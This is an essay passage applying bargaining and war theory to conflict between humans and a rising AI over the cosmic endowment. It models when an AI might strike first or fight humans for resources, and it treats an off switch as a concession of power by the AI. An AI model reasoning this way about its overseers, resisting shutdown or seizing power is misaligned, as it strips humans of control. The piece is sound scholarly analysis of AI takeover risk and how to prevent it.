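Fearon's main example is again 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace. But once Russia was stronger, it would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone produced the war, but it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

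The rising side could try to compensate its opponent in advance. Powell explains that it would have to offer at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting now. If the rising side can't hand over that much today, it has to promise the rest, and it will want to break that promise if power shifts far and fast enough.

Fearon's model shows when advance payment fails. Two risk-neutral sides divide a benefit in each period, and each values the next period's benefit at δ times the current one. The rising side's chance of winning is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ from the next period on, and war costs the declining side *c*. Even if the declining side gets the whole benefit of the current period, it prefers to fight if:

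δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)²

If *p*₁ is 0.2, *p*₂ is 0.9 and war costs nothing, this holds whenever δ is above about 0.22. A transfer in advance can therefore keep the peace only if the current period matters at least four and a half times as much as the next. In a dispute over the cosmic endowment, almost all the value lies in the future, so an AI that hasn't yet reached any galaxies has almost nothing to hand over today.

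### An AI whose chance of winning rises from 20% to 90%

The following two-stage case, which is an illustration, applies this to the AI.

1. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war today and will have a 90% chance later. War destroys a tenth of the prize at either date, and the winner keeps the rest for good. Nobody gets much of value before the later date.
2. If humans fight today, they have an 80% chance of winning, so war is worth 0.8 × *u*(0.9) to them.
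3. If they wait, the AI can make a final offer backed by its better odds. It will leave them barely more than a war would then be worth to them, which is 0.1 × *u*(0.9).
4. Since 0.8 is greater than 0.1, humans fight today.

Risk aversion does not change whether humans fight early or wait. The utility of winning, *u*(0.9), multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so humans with γ = 0.1 fight early, just as humans with linear utility do. They dislike the 20% risk of losing an early war, but the share they would get by waiting is worth no more to them than a later war they would probably lose.

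An early war is also bad for the AI, which can expect only 18% of the universe from it. The AI would therefore gain if it could put part of the universe permanently beyond its own reach. To prevent the war, it must secure for humans a share *y* that they value as much as fighting today:

*y* = 0.8^(1/γ) × 0.9

| Human exponent γ | Share the AI must secure for humans | Share left for the AI |
|---|---|---|
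| 1 (risk-neutral) | 72% | 28% |
| 0.5 | about 58% | about 42% |
| 0.25 | about 37% | about 63% |
| 0.1 | about 10% | about 90% |

If the AI can't commit to a deal, how risk-averse humans are doesn't affect whether they fight. Their risk aversion matters much more when the AI can commit, because it then greatly affects the share of resources they would accept instead of fighting. In every row of the table, the AI does better than it would in a war.

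The share must be very secure, however. If humans with γ = 0.1 thought they had a 10% chance of losing it later, they would need a share of about 28% instead of 10%. If they thought their chance of keeping it was below about 81%, they would reject any share the AI would be willing to give up.

The AI would also be more tempted to take back some of these shares than others. With a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 81% from a later war, so it would rather leave humans up to 19% than fight. It would go to war to recover the 72% that linear humans need, but not the 10% that very cautious humans need, though it could still demand most of that 10% and threaten war if they refused.

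Fearon points out that the declining side also has a commitment problem. If humans could bind themselves to fight later rather than accept less than 10%, the AI would leave them 10% and the early war would be unnecessary. But the risk aversion that makes 10% enough for them also makes this threat hard to believe. When the time came, humans with γ = 0.1 would much prefer a guaranteed 1% to a war they had a 90% chance of losing.

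The result also depends on who has more bargaining power in the later talks. If humans could make the final offer, they would keep 19%, and the very cautious ones would have no reason to fight early. Under the Nash bargaining solution, humans would keep only about 2%, and the very cautious ones would still have a reason to fight early.

### How quickly the AI might gain power

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such a power shift. AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power. They sometimes gain abilities suddenly. And AIs may increasingly improve other AIs, so that each advance speeds up the next.

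We can't tell from this how fast *p* would rise. Models improve predictably in accuracy on the tasks they train on, but a steady gain in accuracy could change *p* a great deal or hardly at all. The change also depends on how quickly humans improve their own defences, perhaps with the help of other AIs. But when nearly all the value lies in the future and the AI will make the final offer, any expected rise in *p*, even one smaller than the jump from 20% to 90%, gives humans a reason to fight early.

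Gradual growth in the AI's power is safer if the AI can compensate humans along the way. Suppose humans discount the future by 1% a year, war costs them nothing, and they can enjoy the whole prize until the AI grows stronger. By Fearon's condition, humans with linear utility would then accept a rise in the AI's chance of winning a war from 20% to only about 20.2% over the next year without fighting. More patient humans would accept an even smaller rise.

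Goldstein adds that a rapid shift leaves the declining side less time to strengthen itself, find allies or reach a settlement. The rising side may also foresee a preventive attack and strike first. In the two-stage case, the AI would strike first only if it expected humans to attack very soon, because what it could expect from war would rise from 18% to 81% if it waited.

To reduce the danger, Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AIs to improve AIs. A rational AI might even want such limits. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give up some of its new strength, since this may save it from attack. He offers this as an explanation for why European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

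But a deal about power can itself shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets humans turn it off. An AI that accepted the switch in return for a promise of galaxies could no longer make humans keep the promise. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift some power.

### Galaxies as a source of power

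A side that gains a share of the universe could use it to press for more. The same problem arose in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon says that one of the main reasons the Finns refused was that they didn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. The two sides then fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

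Thornley and MacAskill have the same worry about giving an AI half the universe. They think modest payments to a cautious AI are much less dangerous, and compare them to the expensive wine a dictator gives his generals. The generals already command troops, so the wine barely helps them stage a coup, but it may make them less eager to try. This argument doesn't apply to a linear AI, because no modest payment would satisfy it.

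The best formal treatment of such prizes is Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In its model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and each division determines their odds of winning a war in the next round. Fearon finds that they never fight if the territory is finely divisible, neither side is risk-seeking, and a small transfer changes the odds only slightly. Instead, one side may gradually give up its territory, because at each step it would lose more by fighting.

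This process ends with the weaker side losing nearly everything if small gains in territory greatly change the odds of winning a war. If the effect is small, the two sides settle into a stable division. When the costs of war are negligible, humans in this model stop conceding once their chance of winning everything is as high as the utility of what they still hold.

We can illustrate this by assuming that each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its share of resources raised to a power *m*. A lower *m* means that resources have less effect on who wins. We also assume that the AI makes all the demands and that war destroys nothing.

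| *m* | Chance of winning with 1% of the galaxies | Where linear humans end up | Where humans with γ = 0.5 end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.01% | with nothing, if they start below 50% | with nothing, if they start below about 69% |
| 1 | 1% | with whatever they start with | with nothing |
| 0.5 | about 9% | with 50% | with nothing |
| 0.25 | about 24% | with 50% | with about 16% |

Risk aversion reduces humans' share in a single negotiation, and it can leave them with nothing after a series of negotiations in which a larger share brings more power. Cautious humans would rather make another concession than risk what they still have in a war, but each concession weakens them. With this formula, they can keep a lasting share only if *m* is below γ. For humans with γ = 0.1, this means that a side with 1% of the galaxies would need about a 39% chance of defeating the side with 99%.

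Fearon shows that the broad pattern holds even when both sides can make offers. But it requires power to change smoothly. If crossing a river or mountain range gives one side a sudden advantage, the two sides may fight over that river or range. Most individual galaxies would probably have little effect on the balance of power, but early control of the Sun's energy could have a large one. A deal that divided distant galaxies evenly might therefore fail over who controlled the Solar System first.

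### Keeping a small share for billions of years

A human share would need protection for an extremely long time, though not forever. On Ord's figures, the expansion of space will cut our Local Group off from all other galaxies in about 150 billion years. If humans held every galaxy in a group like this one, no AI outside it could reach them after that. For a 90% chance of keeping their share that long, their average risk of losing it would have to be less than one in a trillion each year. Renewing a treaty every century seems unlikely to achieve this, so the arrangement would have to become much safer with time.

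If defenders have the advantage between the stars, as Stone and Millidge expect, humans might be able to rely on their own defences. But guarding a border uses up resources, and Powell points out that states may fight because deterring an enemy indefinitely would take more resources than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose each side is equally likely to win a war, and war destroys a tenth of the endowment. Two risk-neutral sides would then rather fight than spend more than a tenth of the endowment on deterrence. If the humans instead had γ = 0.5, peace would still be better for both sides as long as deterrence took less than 32.5%.

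The shape of the human share may matter as well as its size. Goldstein, drawing on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that enemies limit wars by recognising obvious stopping places, such as a shoreline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. He worries that AIs and humans would share few of these, since an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory comparable to ours. This problem should be less serious once both sides own galaxies, because the empty space around a group of galaxies is an obvious border, and a ship that crossed it would be hard to explain away. If the human share were a tenth of all galaxies, scattered rather than grouped together, it would have many more borders for the AI to test.

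A clear border only helps if crossing it has consequences, because an AI whose utility is linear in resources always wants another galaxy. The most durable protection might be a change in what the AI wants. For example, it could build successors that value leaving the human share alone, but humans would need to be able to verify that it had done so.

### Why an AI might doubt human promises

Humans would have trouble making believable promises too. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill list three reasons for an AI to doubt such promises. Its developers control almost everything it sees, so it can't easily check what they tell it. Developers and users will probably make many fake offers to AIs, which will make real ones harder to believe. And if payment is due far in the future, society may have changed so much by then that nobody honours the deal.

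The last reason is especially serious for galaxies. A government that promised half the universe today would be promising on behalf of people who might live millions of years from now. If the AI gave up its ability to fight in the meantime, those people would have little reason to keep the promise. Under the earlier acceptance rule, a linear AI would demand a larger share to make up for this risk, which would make the promise even harder to believe.

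Thornley and MacAskill survey recent proposals for making human offers more credible. Individuals could make personal promises to AIs. Companies could adopt policies on being honest with their AIs, or set up teams to pay them. A charitable trust could have a legal duty to fulfil AIs' reasonable requests. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest reserving certain communication channels for genuine offers and recording commitments in public documents that are hard to fake.

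They think the most important step is for humans to actually pay what they promise. A capable AI would be good at working out the truth, and a long record of kept promises would be evidence in humanity's favour. This should work well for an AI that wants a few hundred dollars, because humans could pay such sums thousands of times. It would do much less to convince a linear AI that humans would hand over billions of galaxies, because someone who always repays small debts may still not repay a huge one.

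The most ambitious proposal is to give AIs legal rights. Peter Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) begins with a game in which humanity and an AI each decide whether to attack the other. If both hold back, each gets 3,000 units of utility, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, so both attack, even though both would be better off if neither did.

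Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs the rights to make contracts and own property could change these incentives. An AI that could sell its work and keep the proceeds would gain from continued peace, and so would the humans it traded with. In their game, trade would have to make peace worth more than the 5,000 units from a successful attack.

For an AI with satiable values, ordinary trade could easily be worth that much. A linear AI would compare its income with a chance of gaining billions of galaxies, so nothing it could earn on Earth would come close. It would need property rights over a large part of the universe, which would be valuable only if humans were still willing and able to respect them later. Courts also offer humans little protection from an AI that has become stronger than the governments that enforce court rulings.

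### AIs that can bind themselves

Advanced AIs might be able to make commitments that humans can't. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes how two such AIs, Alice and Bob, might divide a resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a fixed procedure that determines what it demands and what it does if they fail to agree. A program can take the other's program into account. For example, Alice's might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he refuses.

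Before settling on a program, the AIs can make partial commitments. One might hand its later decisions to a successor that its developers trained to follow a particular decision theory. Another might have strong norms of impartial bargaining written in a public document that others can audit. Each AI can also choose whether to learn about the other's commitments. The bargaining ends when their demands are compatible, or when both have locked in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%. If the demands are incompatible, each AI carries out its plan for disagreement, which may be war.

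Commitments like these could solve the problem of the rising AI. In the two-stage case, the AI could bind itself and its successors to leave linear humans 72% as long as they didn't attack. It would then get 28%, instead of the 18% it could expect from an early war. The model also includes programs that have an opening demand and a separate procedure for renegotiating it, so two incompatible demands don't have to lead straight to war.

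The same abilities could also cause wars. In the running example, with even odds and γ = 0.5, an AI that visibly bound itself to accept no less than 77% would in effect have made the final offer, because humans would be better off conceding than fighting. But if humans had already bound themselves to fight unless they got at least 40%, the two demands would add up to 117% and war would follow.

An AI might try to avoid this pressure by refusing to learn what its opponent has committed to. If Alice can't see Bob's commitment, Bob can't use it to influence her. But Bob can refuse to look too, and both might then lock in demands that the other would never have accepted. The model is deliberately built without the assumption that the AIs predict each other accurately, so intelligence alone doesn't rule out this outcome.

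It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither AI has private information. Both assumptions are much harder to satisfy when one party is human. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs, but humans would need reliable tools for understanding the AI before they could trust its promise. Without those tools, they would still have reason to fight early, even if the AI really had bound itself. An AI might have just as much trouble trusting humans, because later governments can undo the laws and treaties that humans make.

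A reader of the model suggested softer commitments, in which incompatible demands lead to limited losses instead of total war. If both sides insisted on 51%, each would destroy a little of the other's share as a penalty, leaving both with 47%. Risk-averse humans should find this far better than an evenly matched war. A linear AI would also prefer it to a war that destroyed a tenth of the prize, because an even chance of winning the rest is worth 45% to it. But if war destroyed almost nothing, fighting would be worth nearly 50% to the AI, so it would rather fight than accept the penalty.
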